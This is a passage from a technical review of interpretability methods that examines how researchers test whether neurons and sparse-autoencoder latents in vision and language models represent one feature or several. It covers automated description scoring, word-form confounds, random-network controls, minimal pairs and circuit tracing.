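| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

People did not see faces in the evolved images that face cells responded to strongly, although they found these slightly more face-like than the other evolved images. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces rather than to faces as a category.

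Across natural images, the cells' firing rates rose with people's ratings (average correlation 0.44), and some of this relationship remained among objects other than faces. "Face" therefore predicts the cells' behaviour quite well on natural images. More photographs would not have revealed that it fails on images with the relevant visual features but no face, because those images had to be created.

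An obvious weakness of the study, which the team acknowledges, is that it compared monkey neurons with human judgments. A monkey might see a face where a person does not. The results also count against the description "face" without providing a replacement.

*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* studies responses to objects in which people see faces, such as a leather belt with two dark holes. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of each recording site's responses, using only images that contained neither real nor illusory faces. The model could still account for the cells' preference for illusory faces. This tests a description on a group of inputs left out of the fitting, with a formula as the description instead of a phrase.

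*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* found a limit to such predictions. The study estimated which combination of visual properties each face cell preferred, once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to faces. The two combinations were unrelated overall, but a moment-by-moment analysis showed that they agreed at first and diverged about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. For these cells, a rule learned from objects applies to faces only briefly, so whether there seems to be one feature depends on when the responses are measured.

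### Seven arguments for one feature

Researchers can run more kinds of test on artificial networks than on brains because they can read every weight. Olah and colleagues recommend testing other features with the seven arguments they used for InceptionV1's curve detectors. These neurons form a family, and each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle.

| What to examine | Result for the curve detectors |
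|---|---|
| 1. Synthetic images that maximise the activation | They reliably show curves. |
| 2. Natural images at several levels of activation | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones from imperfect or slightly turned curves. |
| 3. Test images drawn for the purpose | The neurons respond to drawn curves near their preferred angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. |
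| 4. Gradual changes to one image | As an image rotates, one detector stops firing and the detector for the next angle starts. |
| 5. Weights leading into the unit | They amount to a method for detecting curves, and nothing in them suggests a second cause of firing. |
| 6. Later units that use its output | They detect things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals. |
| 7. A replica with weights set by hand | It behaves much like the original. |

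The first four tests use inputs. Drawn images can show the property without the things that accompany it in photographs. Here they also include lines and corners, which resemble curves but don't fit the description. Moderate activations are worth checking too, because a correct description should predict which inputs activate the unit weakly, as "curve at this angle" does.

All four arguments depend on choosing the right inputs. An investigator who never thinks of trying dice will not find out that a unit fires on them. The fifth argument partly makes up for this, because a strong second cause of firing should leave a trace in the weights whether or not anyone has thought of it. This argument is not conclusive even for curve detectors, since Olah and colleagues could not explain many of the smaller weights. It is also harder to apply in a language model, where the units that feed into a neuron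 may be as difficult to interpret as the neuron itself.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

A dictionary can contain a million latents, and making seven arguments for each one would take a lot of work. Researchers therefore use one language model to write a description from examples and a second one to test it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the older standard method and several that need less compute.

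The older method is simulation, in which the second model predicts how strongly the unit will activate at each token. NeuronScope's correlation score uses this method. Detection is simpler: the model reads a whole passage and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marks match the tokens where the unit fires. Two other methods don't require a model to make a judgement. Surprisal scoring tests whether the description makes activating texts easier for a language model to predict, and embedding scoring uses the description as a search query and tests whether activating texts rank highest.

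Comparing a description's fuzzing and detection scores can help identify what it misses. If it names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they matter, it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The examples given to the first model also affect the result. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss much of what the unit responds to. Sampling evenly across all activation levels can produce descriptions too broad to be useful.

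### How a vague description scores well

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score because of how the test inputs are chosen. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for example, the judging model receives ten of a unit's strongest examples and fifteen random ones. For the "don't stop" unit, all ten strong examples would contain "stop", and the fifteen random ones probably would not. The "stop" description and the correct one would then both classify all 25 examples correctly.

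The remedy is to include harder non-examples, in this case sentences about bus stops. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds them automatically by choosing texts in which the latent under test does not fire but a latent with a similar decoder direction does. It also uses separate sets of articles for writing the descriptions and for testing them. Two language models test each other's descriptions.

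Another remedy, also part of PRISM's score, is to write new texts from the description and run them through the network. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one latent had a published description about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The latent responded to code in the programming language Dart, and texts written from this narrower description activated it strongly.

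Random test inputs can also fail to reveal a second feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000 altogether. A random sample of text may well contain neither, and then a judge who always answers "does not fire" is right every time, whatever the description says. Adding examples that strongly activate the latent helps only if they include both triggers. If one trigger is nine times as common as the other, a description that ignores the rarer one still covers 90 per cent of the firing examples.

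These methods have a more basic limitation as tests of whether several contexts share one feature, because they hold back individual texts but not whole groups. The model that writes the description has usually seen examples of every common context, so a list such as "knife, fork or spoon" can score about as well as "cutlery". Researchers could fix this quite easily by grouping the examples by context and withholding one group at a time from that model.

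### When the unit should fire and does not

Even a good description may cover inputs that don't activate the unit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for this that needs no description. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked the model to write ten more of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

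The test covered 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents whose descriptions had scored 0.9 or more on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poorly written texts don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. When people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate the latent with real examples, they judged 79 per cent indistinguishable, compared with 83 per cent for texts that had activated it.

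These latents have low recall for the property that people see in their examples. They may represent a narrower feature than anyone has noticed, or respond to the property unreliably. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, which fits with narrower latents taking over some of the cases.

In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents with the highest values can be active at once. A latent can therefore stop firing because other latents' values have risen above it, even if its own value has hardly changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that latents in these SAEs often fail to fire when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. This happens mainly to rare latents, and a latent's distance from the cutoff helps predict it. Investigators should check a latent's pre-cutoff value before counting its failure to fire against a description.

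### How far to trust a score

By 2026, several teams had begun testing the scores themselves. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time: the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent.

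Average scores looked stable, but scores for individual latents did not. With simulation or detection, the ten best latents under one random sample of examples overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, and even rewording a description without changing its meaning altered the scores. A score from a single sample is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular unit is polysemantic. Repeating the test with several samples takes little extra work and shows how much the score varies.

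A high score may not depend on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of latents. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages that did not activate the latent and 1.9 in passages that did. A rule that used only the number of marked tokens and the number expected in non-activating passages reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

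When Chen rebuilt the tests without the clue and reran one of the models, its score hardly changed, so the language models may not have been counting marks. Chen also doesn't show that published rankings of latents are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the description can reach 0.97. A useful control is to shuffle the descriptions so that each latent gets one that belongs to another. On ordinary text without such clues, one model's simulation score was 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions did matter in that case.

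### When nobody has the concept

An investigator can accept a description too easily, but can also make the opposite mistake of calling a unit polysemantic because they don't know the concept its contexts share.

This could have happened with a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues call high-low frequency detectors. Each responds to fine detail on one side of its field of view and smooth, blurry content on the other, such as an animal's fur against an out-of-focus lawn or a brick wall against the sky. These images would look unrelated if they were sorted by the objects in them. Olah and colleagues write that the neurons confused them at first but seemed "simple and elegant" in retrospect. The pattern often marks the edge of an object, especially when the background is out of focus, so it makes sense for the network to detect it. All seven kinds of argument also apply to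 these neurons, given the right description.

The appendix of *Feature Visualization* mentions neurons that react to both satellite dishes and sombreros. The two objects have similar shapes, so someone who looks at shape would test such a neuron on a parasol or an upturned wok before deciding whether it is polysemantic, while someone who groups objects by their use might call it polysemantic without that test.

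A comment in an online forum discussion extends the idea with a hypothetical model that monitors a physical system. The model has a direction that tracks the system's entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many ways its particles could be arranged without changing its overall state. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees the reading go up when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. These seem to have little in common, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

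New inputs could correct this mistake. When an ideal gas expands into an empty chamber, its entropy rises, although it neither warms nor mixes with anything. If somebody removes the wall between two samples of the same gas at the same temperature and pressure, the particles mix but the entropy stays the same. "Warming or mixing" gives the wrong prediction in both cases, and "entropy" gives the right one. But a person who lacks the concept of entropy is unlikely to think of these tests.

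The same confusion can arise with simple arithmetic. Because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a network can multiply two numbers by using their sum and their difference. A unit that responds to x + y will fire when x is large and y is zero, or when y is large and x is zero. Someone who changes one number at a time will report two separate triggers, large x and large y. If these were the triggers, the unit would fire when x is 5 and y is −5, but it doesn't, because the sum is zero.

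An unknown concept can't be the default explanation, however, because no experiment could rule one out, even for cats and cars. The suggestion becomes testable once it leads to a prediction, which doesn't have to come from a phrase. As in the study of illusory faces, researchers can fit a model to the unit's responses in some groups and use it to predict the responses in a group they left out. The model should use properties of the input, not the activations that feed into the unit. With enough data, a model based on those activations would recover the unit's own weights and predict every group correctly, even for a polysemantic unit. If the input-based model succeeds on group after group, the contexts probably share a property, even if nobody can name it yet. If it keeps failing, separate features become more likely, although a model with better measurements of the input might still succeed.

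## Ruling out a shared word or another surface cue

A description can correctly predict which new inputs activate a unit and still name the wrong property, if that property nearly always occurs with some surface cue. In a language model, the most obvious cue is the word itself. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and the embedding of "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about money or a river. The model can distinguish the two meanings only after later layers mix in information from the surrounding words. A unit that responds to the embedding's contribution will fire on both meanings. Its top examples would form two groups, finance and rivers, and an investigator might call it polysemantic.

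### Separating the word from its meaning

To measure how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have labelled words with their dictionary senses. They chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two senses far apart in the lexical database WordNet and between 5 and 15 sentences per sense. They then compared neuron activations at the chosen word in four kinds of sentence pair:

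| Word | Meaning | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Two sentences about a financial bank |
| Same | Different | A financial bank and a river bank |
| Different | Same | A financial bank and a lender |
| Different | Different | A financial bank and a kitchen |

The study covered nine models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2-70B with 70 billion, and used three measures of overlap. The first was the cosine similarity of the two sentences' activations. The second was the number of neurons active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one, where a neuron counted as active if the size of its activation was above the median for that sentence. The third was the average difference in activation among the neurons active in both, where a smaller difference means more overlap. On all three measures, pairs that shared both word and meaning overlapped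 most, followed by pairs that shared only the word, pairs that shared only the meaning, and unrelated pairs.

The lexical contribution ratio summarises the result:

R = (overlap with only the word shared − overlap with only the meaning shared) / (overlap with both shared − overlap with neither shared)

In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning, a difference of 0.041. That difference was 0.45 of the full range from unrelated pairs to pairs sharing everything, so the full range was about 0.041/0.45, or 0.09.

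If a shared word adds an amount w to the overlap and a shared meaning adds m, the ratio equals (w − m)/(w + m), so a ratio of zero would mean equal contributions. For LLaMA-2-70B, the ratio of 0.45 gives a w of about 0.066 and an m of about 0.025, so the word accounts for nearly three quarters of the range, not 45 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two contributions simply add together. Ait Hou and Hwa found departures from this of less than 0.04 in every model, but a departure near 0.04 would matter a great deal in a model whose full range is 0.09.

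The ratio probably also understates the contribution of meaning. Synonyms are rarely exact, and the collection contained usable ones for only 251 of the 407 words. Two senses of a word can be related even when WordNet places them far apart, as with a person's mouth and the mouth of a river, so some of the overlap attributed to the word may come from their related meanings.

Some of the overlap may also reflect missing information, because GPT-2 and most of the other models process text from left to right. When they reach "bank", they cannot use a mention of a river later in the sentence. BERT uses context from both directions, and its ratio had fallen to 0.28 by the ninth layer, compared with 0.45 in GPT-2. The two models were closer in the last layer, at 0.21 and 0.29.

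Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the network does more than inherit the effect from its embeddings. In GPT-2, the ratio rises from 0.71 in the raw embeddings to 0.74 in the first layer, then drops to 0.63 in the second and stays below the embedding value. In BERT, it is below the embedding value from the first layer on. A simpler reading is that the word signal comes from the embeddings and meaning plays a larger part in later layers.

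### Neurons that ignore the meaning

The overlap measures describe whole layers. For single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa define a sense selectivity index:

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

Here μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations on sentences with meaning A and meaning B, and σ is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. If a neuron averages 3.0 on financial banks and 2.8 on river banks, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its index is 0.4. In the study, a neuron counts as sense-selective if its index is above 2, and as sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. In the four smallest models, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective for a typical word at each of the 12 layers reported.

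With so few sentences, the index is noisy. Suppose activations follow a bell curve. With ten sentences per meaning, a neuron whose true index is 0.8 would score below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. With five, about 1 per cent of neurons with no preference would score above 2, which is as large as the share of neurons that the study counts as selective.

The index also compares only averages. A neuron might fire at 4 on half the sentences about finance, at 0 on the other half, and at 2 on every sentence about rivers. Its index would be zero, even though it responds differently to the two meanings. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the full distributions of activations, using a score that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that do not overlap.

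Ait Hou and Hwa next trained simple classifiers to predict a word's meaning from different groups of neurons. The classifiers were right 91.1 per cent of the time with sense-selective neurons, 68.9 per cent with random neurons, and 41.9 per cent with sense-blind neurons. Part of this gap is expected, because the researchers had also used the sense labels to define the groups. More surprisingly, the classifiers identified the word itself about equally well from all three groups, around 85 per cent of the time.

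The team also looked for "form detectors", neurons that respond steadily to one word and more strongly to it than to others, without using sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3 per cent of these neurons were sense-blind and 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. This check is less independent than it seems, because a neuron that fires for only one of a word's meanings would not respond steadily to the word and would be unlikely to qualify.

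Finally, they replaced the activations of matched groups of neurons in GPT-2 with average values and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The test used 53 words and 142 neurons per group.

| Neurons replaced | Change on meaning A | Change on meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
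| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for B is clear, but the result for A is not, because replacing random neurons shifted perplexity even more, in the opposite direction. Replacing the sense-blind neurons made little difference to either meaning. These neurons may carry only the word, as the study suggests, but they may also do very little, or other neurons may carry the same information.

### Unified by form

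Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sense-blind neurons should not count as evidence of superposition (the storage of more features than there are dimensions). That seems right for a neuron that fires on "bank" in any sense and on nothing else. It has one feature, the word, just as the "coff" latent in Llama 3.1 has one feature, a string of letters. But the contexts that activate the neuron share a word form rather than a meaning, so editing a model through it to change output about lenders would probably change output about river banks too.

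Such cases seem to explain only a small part of apparent polysemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa propose a correction that lowers the polysemanticity score of form detectors. In GPT-2, it reclassified 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4 per cent on average across layers, leaving about nine in ten flagged. They call these figures a conservative lower bound, because the correction uses only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. They also report that about 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word, but those inputs came from a dataset built around ambiguous words.

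SAE latents showed the same pattern. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both meanings, and this share changed little in a dictionary four times as large. In the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, this was 3 to 10 latents per word. A latent that fires on every noun, or on every word near the start of a sentence, also counts as blending two meanings, even though it has no particular connection with the word.

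### The case of latent 5132

The study's main example is latent 5132, in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. It is sense-blind for 232 of the study's words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Its automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but Ait Hou and Hwa reject that label and say the latent encodes lexical form.

The label is probably right, but "foot", "church" and "kick" have no form in common, and a detector for the word "foot" should not fire on "church". Neuronpedia lists this latent as active on 47.488 per cent of tokens. The site's statistics for the same dictionary come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, not from the study's ambiguous words. A latent that fired on a random half of all tokens would also look sense-blind for many words, because it would fire about equally often on both meanings. The tokens that this latent makes the model more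 likely to write don't clarify what it represents either, since they include "Merit", "Rohingya" and a closing bracket followed by a question mark.

Better candidates come from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. Some track the position of a token in a sentence or paragraph, and some respond to nouns, verbs and other content words. Others seem to follow the current topic. One appeared to track facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another.

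A latent for content words would fire on "foot", "church" and "kick" but rarely on "the" or "of". A latent for position would respond differently to the same word elsewhere in the text. All 407 of Ait Hou and Hwa's words are nouns or verbs, so we can't tell from them whether a latent responds to content words or to words in general. Latent 5132 may fit none of these descriptions, as Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. When they removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, hardly any dense latents appeared, so these latents reflect something in the network. For now, "word-form detector" is the wrong description of latent 5132, and there isn't enough evidence to call it multifaceted or polysemantic.

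### Running the analysis on a random network

A network can respond consistently to a word without any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored descriptions of the latents by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. At the largest size, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. In another control, each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

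This suggests that a stable embedding for each word is enough to produce latents with good scores. Random layers scramble the embedding of "bank" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a latent for it. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas latents in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The scores did not reflect this difference, though they separated trained from random networks better in small models. Earlier studies of one-layer models and chess models had also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

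*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social situations in a dead fish. The investigator calculates some score for the trained network and for B randomised versions of it. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

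The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100. In one example, classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than with 100 randomised networks.

Stricter criteria can separate trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw dimensions of untrained models for 175 features. None passed the threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between embeddings. It used only one random initialization per model, so the figures could differ with others.

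In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE but left the trained network intact. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. High scores therefore do not show that a dictionary has learned the right directions. However, one of the baselines was far from fully random. It only had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which left up to 36 per cent of the direction's squared length free to change.

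The word-form study has no random-network control, but one would probably give a ratio close to 1, higher than in any trained model. With random embeddings, "lender" would resemble "bank" no more than "kitchen" does, and random layers could separate the two kinds of bank only through other words in the sentences, such as "loan" or "canoe". If the ratio is close to 1, learning isn't needed to explain why shared words produce more overlap than shared meanings, and the interesting quantity is how far training lowers the ratio.

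If random networks produce the same result as the trained network, the result is no evidence of a learned feature. The trained network may still use the signal, because later layers can learn to use something the embeddings already provide. The result of the comparison can also depend on which parts of the control network are random. Suppose a network with trained embeddings and random later layers reproduces a common response to "knife", "fork" and "spoon", but a fully random network does not. Then the similarity was already present in the learned embeddings, and the later layers need not have created it.

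A single unit is harder to compare because a random network has no counterpart to it. If the investigator picked the unit from thousands because its contexts seemed to belong together, the fair comparison is with the best unit that the same search finds in each random network. Almost any unit selected this way would look impressive next to an average random unit.

### Building minimal pairs

A random network shows what the architecture and embeddings can produce on their own. Finding out which property a unit responds to requires minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one respect.

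Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They first inserted a few tokens strongly associated with each latent, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Counting small effects, between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model then wrote non-reasoning text containing the suspected cue, and paraphrased reasoning text to remove the cue while keeping the meaning. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature under this test.

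This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for many of these latents. The final result is harder to interpret, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples to each description, and it might find them for almost any description, including a good one. Running the same search on latents with well-established features would show how often that happens. Adding the cue without the property and keeping the property without the cue are still useful changes, because they test for opposite mistakes.

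The sentences below test whether a unit represents financial institutions. They share the same frame, and the context comes before the final word so that a model that processes text from left to right can use it. The table shows whether the unit should fire on the final word under each of four descriptions of the unit.

| Sentence | Financial institution | The word "bank" | Financial topic | Any noun in this position |
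|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan was late, so he went back to the bank. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The canoe was late, so he went back to the bank. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The loan was late, so he went back to the lender. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The canoe was late, so he went back to the shore. | No | No | No | Yes |
| The loan was late, so he went back to the kitchen. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

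Each of the four descriptions implies a different pattern. Without the kitchen sentence, "financial institution" and "financial topic" would imply the same one. A unit may also follow none of the four patterns. For example, it might fire on "bank" only when the topic is finance, so the investigator should test combinations of changes as well as single changes.

An investigator who proposes a unifying feature needs pairs like these for every activation context, because different contexts can depend on different cues. For the cutlery neuron, "fork" could appear in a sentence about dinner and in one about a road, and "spoon" in a recipe and in a list of museum exhibits. The investigator should also replace each word with another name for the same object, and replace the fork with a napkin. In drawings, the cue may lie around the part being tested, as when an "eye" latent responds to a circle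 only if the surrounding lines suggest a face.

One pair is not enough, because the swapped words also differ in frequency, length and usual neighbours. Using ten pairs with different words and frames makes it less likely that any one of these differences explains the result. If the change had no real effect, all ten pairs would shift in the same direction only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

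## Tracing how each situation activates the unit

Minimal pairs show which changes to an input make a unit fire, but not how the input activates the unit. Two activation contexts may activate it through the same earlier units or entirely different ones. Researchers can find out which by working backwards from the unit.

### Following the inputs backwards

An investigator can trace a neuron's activation back one step by multiplying each earlier unit's activation by its weight. These products are the units' contributions, and they form the entries of Foote's neuron embedding. The weights are the same for every input, so comparing contexts requires the contributions. The investigator can average the contributions over each context's examples and calculate the cosine similarity between the two averages. A cosine near 1 means that largely the same earlier units activate the neuron in both contexts,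 and a cosine near 0 means that different ones do.

Suppose a dog-head neuron takes input from detectors for left-facing heads, right-facing heads and fur. With invented numbers, a left-facing dog might produce the contributions (4, 0, 1) and a right-facing dog (0, 4, 1). The neuron receives a total of 5 either way, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is only 1/17, or about 0.06.

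Language models are harder to trace because information also moves between tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by using a cross-layer transcoder. On a given prompt, the contribution of an earlier latent s to a later latent t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w adds up the weights along all the direct paths from s to t. To make the sums exact, they hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which govern how much information each token receives from earlier ones. The method therefore shows what information arrived from an earlier token, but not why the model fetched it. Some contributions also come from error terms, which stand for activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Two contexts could share a source that is hidden there.

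It would be quicker to read the weights without running any prompts, but this can mislead. Latents that never fire together can still have a large weight between them, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. When they ranked the weights into a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest links were to latents with no clear connection to games. Their correction multiplies the fixed weight V by a measure of how strongly the two latents fire together:

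V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here E is the average over a dataset. The corrected ranking made more sense, but it also promoted some links with tiny weights, so it relies heavily on which latents fire together. Because it averages over all contexts, it can't show which source contributes in which context. To find that out, the investigator has to calculate the contributions separately for each context.

### Dogs facing left and right

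Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1, which has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog. It works as follows:

1. The network has separate units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and builds them up along two mirrored pathways over three layers.
2. Each stage of one pathway has a counterpart in the other. For example, the units for a head with a neck look for the head on opposite sides.
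3. At each stage, the pathways inhibit each other through negative weights. Evidence for a left-facing head lowers the activity of the right-facing units, and the reverse, which sharpens the contrast.
4. Finally, some units receive positive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

Olah and colleagues call this pattern unioning over cases. The last step adds the signals from the two pathways and also aligns them spatially. The region in which each pathway excites the final unit extends from the centre in a different direction, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs converge on the same point. We would not expect this alignment if the network merely stored two unrelated signals in one neuron.

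The network could have learned a simpler unit that detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. That unit would also respond to dogs facing either way, but through only one route. Whether a dog-head unit has one route or two therefore depends on how the network learned to detect dog heads, and not only on what the unit represents. Even in this network, the two routes are not entirely separate, because some parts of heads also influence the final units without going through either one.

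### Cars among the dogs

InceptionV1's car detector in layer mixed4c has a similarly readable circuit, which detects windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, each dog neuron that carries the car signal has two separate sources, as the dog-head unit does. Comparing contributions would give a low cosine in both cases.

The difference is how later layers can use the combined signal. A layer that helps identify breeds can use the fact that the picture contains a dog's head, whichever way it faces. A signal that means "dog or car" is of little use to a classifier that has to label dogs and cars differently, so later layers have to separate the two again using the other neurons that carry the car signal. Olah and colleagues think this arrangement saves neurons for more important tasks. They also point out that the network already had a clean car detector,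 so the mixing was not due to an inability to tell cars from dogs. A similar explanation may apply to neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars.

### What the routes leave open

Separate routes do not refute the idea that two contexts share a feature. Sometimes a single feature even requires them, as an argument by Ameisen and colleagues shows. Consider a latent that fires when two numbers add up to 5. If it took its input directly from detectors for the first number x and the second number y, the amount it received would have the form g(x) + h(y), and

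[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the latent fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then also be above the threshold, so the latent also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, though it shouldn't. The network needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations of numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues found such a step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds latents for sums that end in 5. By the same reasoning, 37 + 58, which also ends in 5, needs a different latent for the combination of 7 and 8. An investigator who treated each source as a separate feature would wrongly split a detector for sums ending in 5 into one feature for each pair of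 digits.

A shared route also does not prove that different contexts express one feature. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) traced a latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on forms of the word "all". On the prompt "The team completed all", the largest contributions to its activation came from the embedding of "all" (8.91) and from an earlier latent for the same word (8.03). If other sentences containing "all" activate it in the same way, they share a word but not necessarily a meaning.

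The earlier unit may also be polysemantic itself. If a unit takes its input from one of InceptionV1's mixed dog-and-car neurons, dogs and cars both reach it through the same connection, so the cosine is 1, but only because the mixing happened one layer earlier. Tracing further back would reveal the two sources. Tracing too far back would make the sources look shared again, because dogs and cars probably both depend on the same simple edge detectors, and every route starts from the pixels. A report of shared or separate sources therefore means little unless it states which layers the investigator compared.

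Details of the wiring can help show whether the routes belong together. In the dog-head circuit, the matching stages and aligned snouts suggest that the network handles the two orientations as versions of one thing. An investigator can also test the routes by setting the weights from the left-facing pathway to zero. The final unit should then respond less to left-facing dogs and about as much as before to right-facing ones. But cutting the car input to a mixed neuron would reduce its response to cars in the same selective way, so this test confirms that the routes exist without showing whether they belong together.

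Testing the unit on new inputs is more informative. A dog looking straight at the camera fits the description "dog head" but belongs to neither the left-facing nor the right-facing pathway, so a strong response would favour "dog head" over "left-facing or right-facing dog head". The most direct evidence is how later layers use the unit's output, in particular whether they use it the same way whichever pathway activated the unit.

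### Splitting a unit by its sources

Several methods nevertheless divide a unit mainly because it has separate sources. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assume that every "pure" feature has its own circuit. For each neuron in the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They then estimated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the neuron by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that unit would alter the neuron. The k-means algorithm used these contributions to divide the images into two groups, each of which became a "virtual" neuron. The network stays the same, and a new image is assigned to the virtual neuron with the closest pattern of contributions.

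An older approach groups the images by the activations of the whole layer, which reflect everything in the picture, including things irrelevant to the neuron. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations differ between its images because some also contain aeroplanes and others boats. Contributions largely ignore such differences. To compare the methods, Dreyer and colleagues embedded the relevant part of each image with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. Judged by these embeddings, PURE separated the groups better than the older method in all three networks, with two to five groups.

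The comparison shows that contributions are a better basis for grouping than whole-layer activations, but it doesn't show that the neurons needed splitting. Only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in one network, ResNet-50, showed a large improvement when their images were divided in two. Dreyer and colleagues think most of the neurons represent a single feature or close to it.

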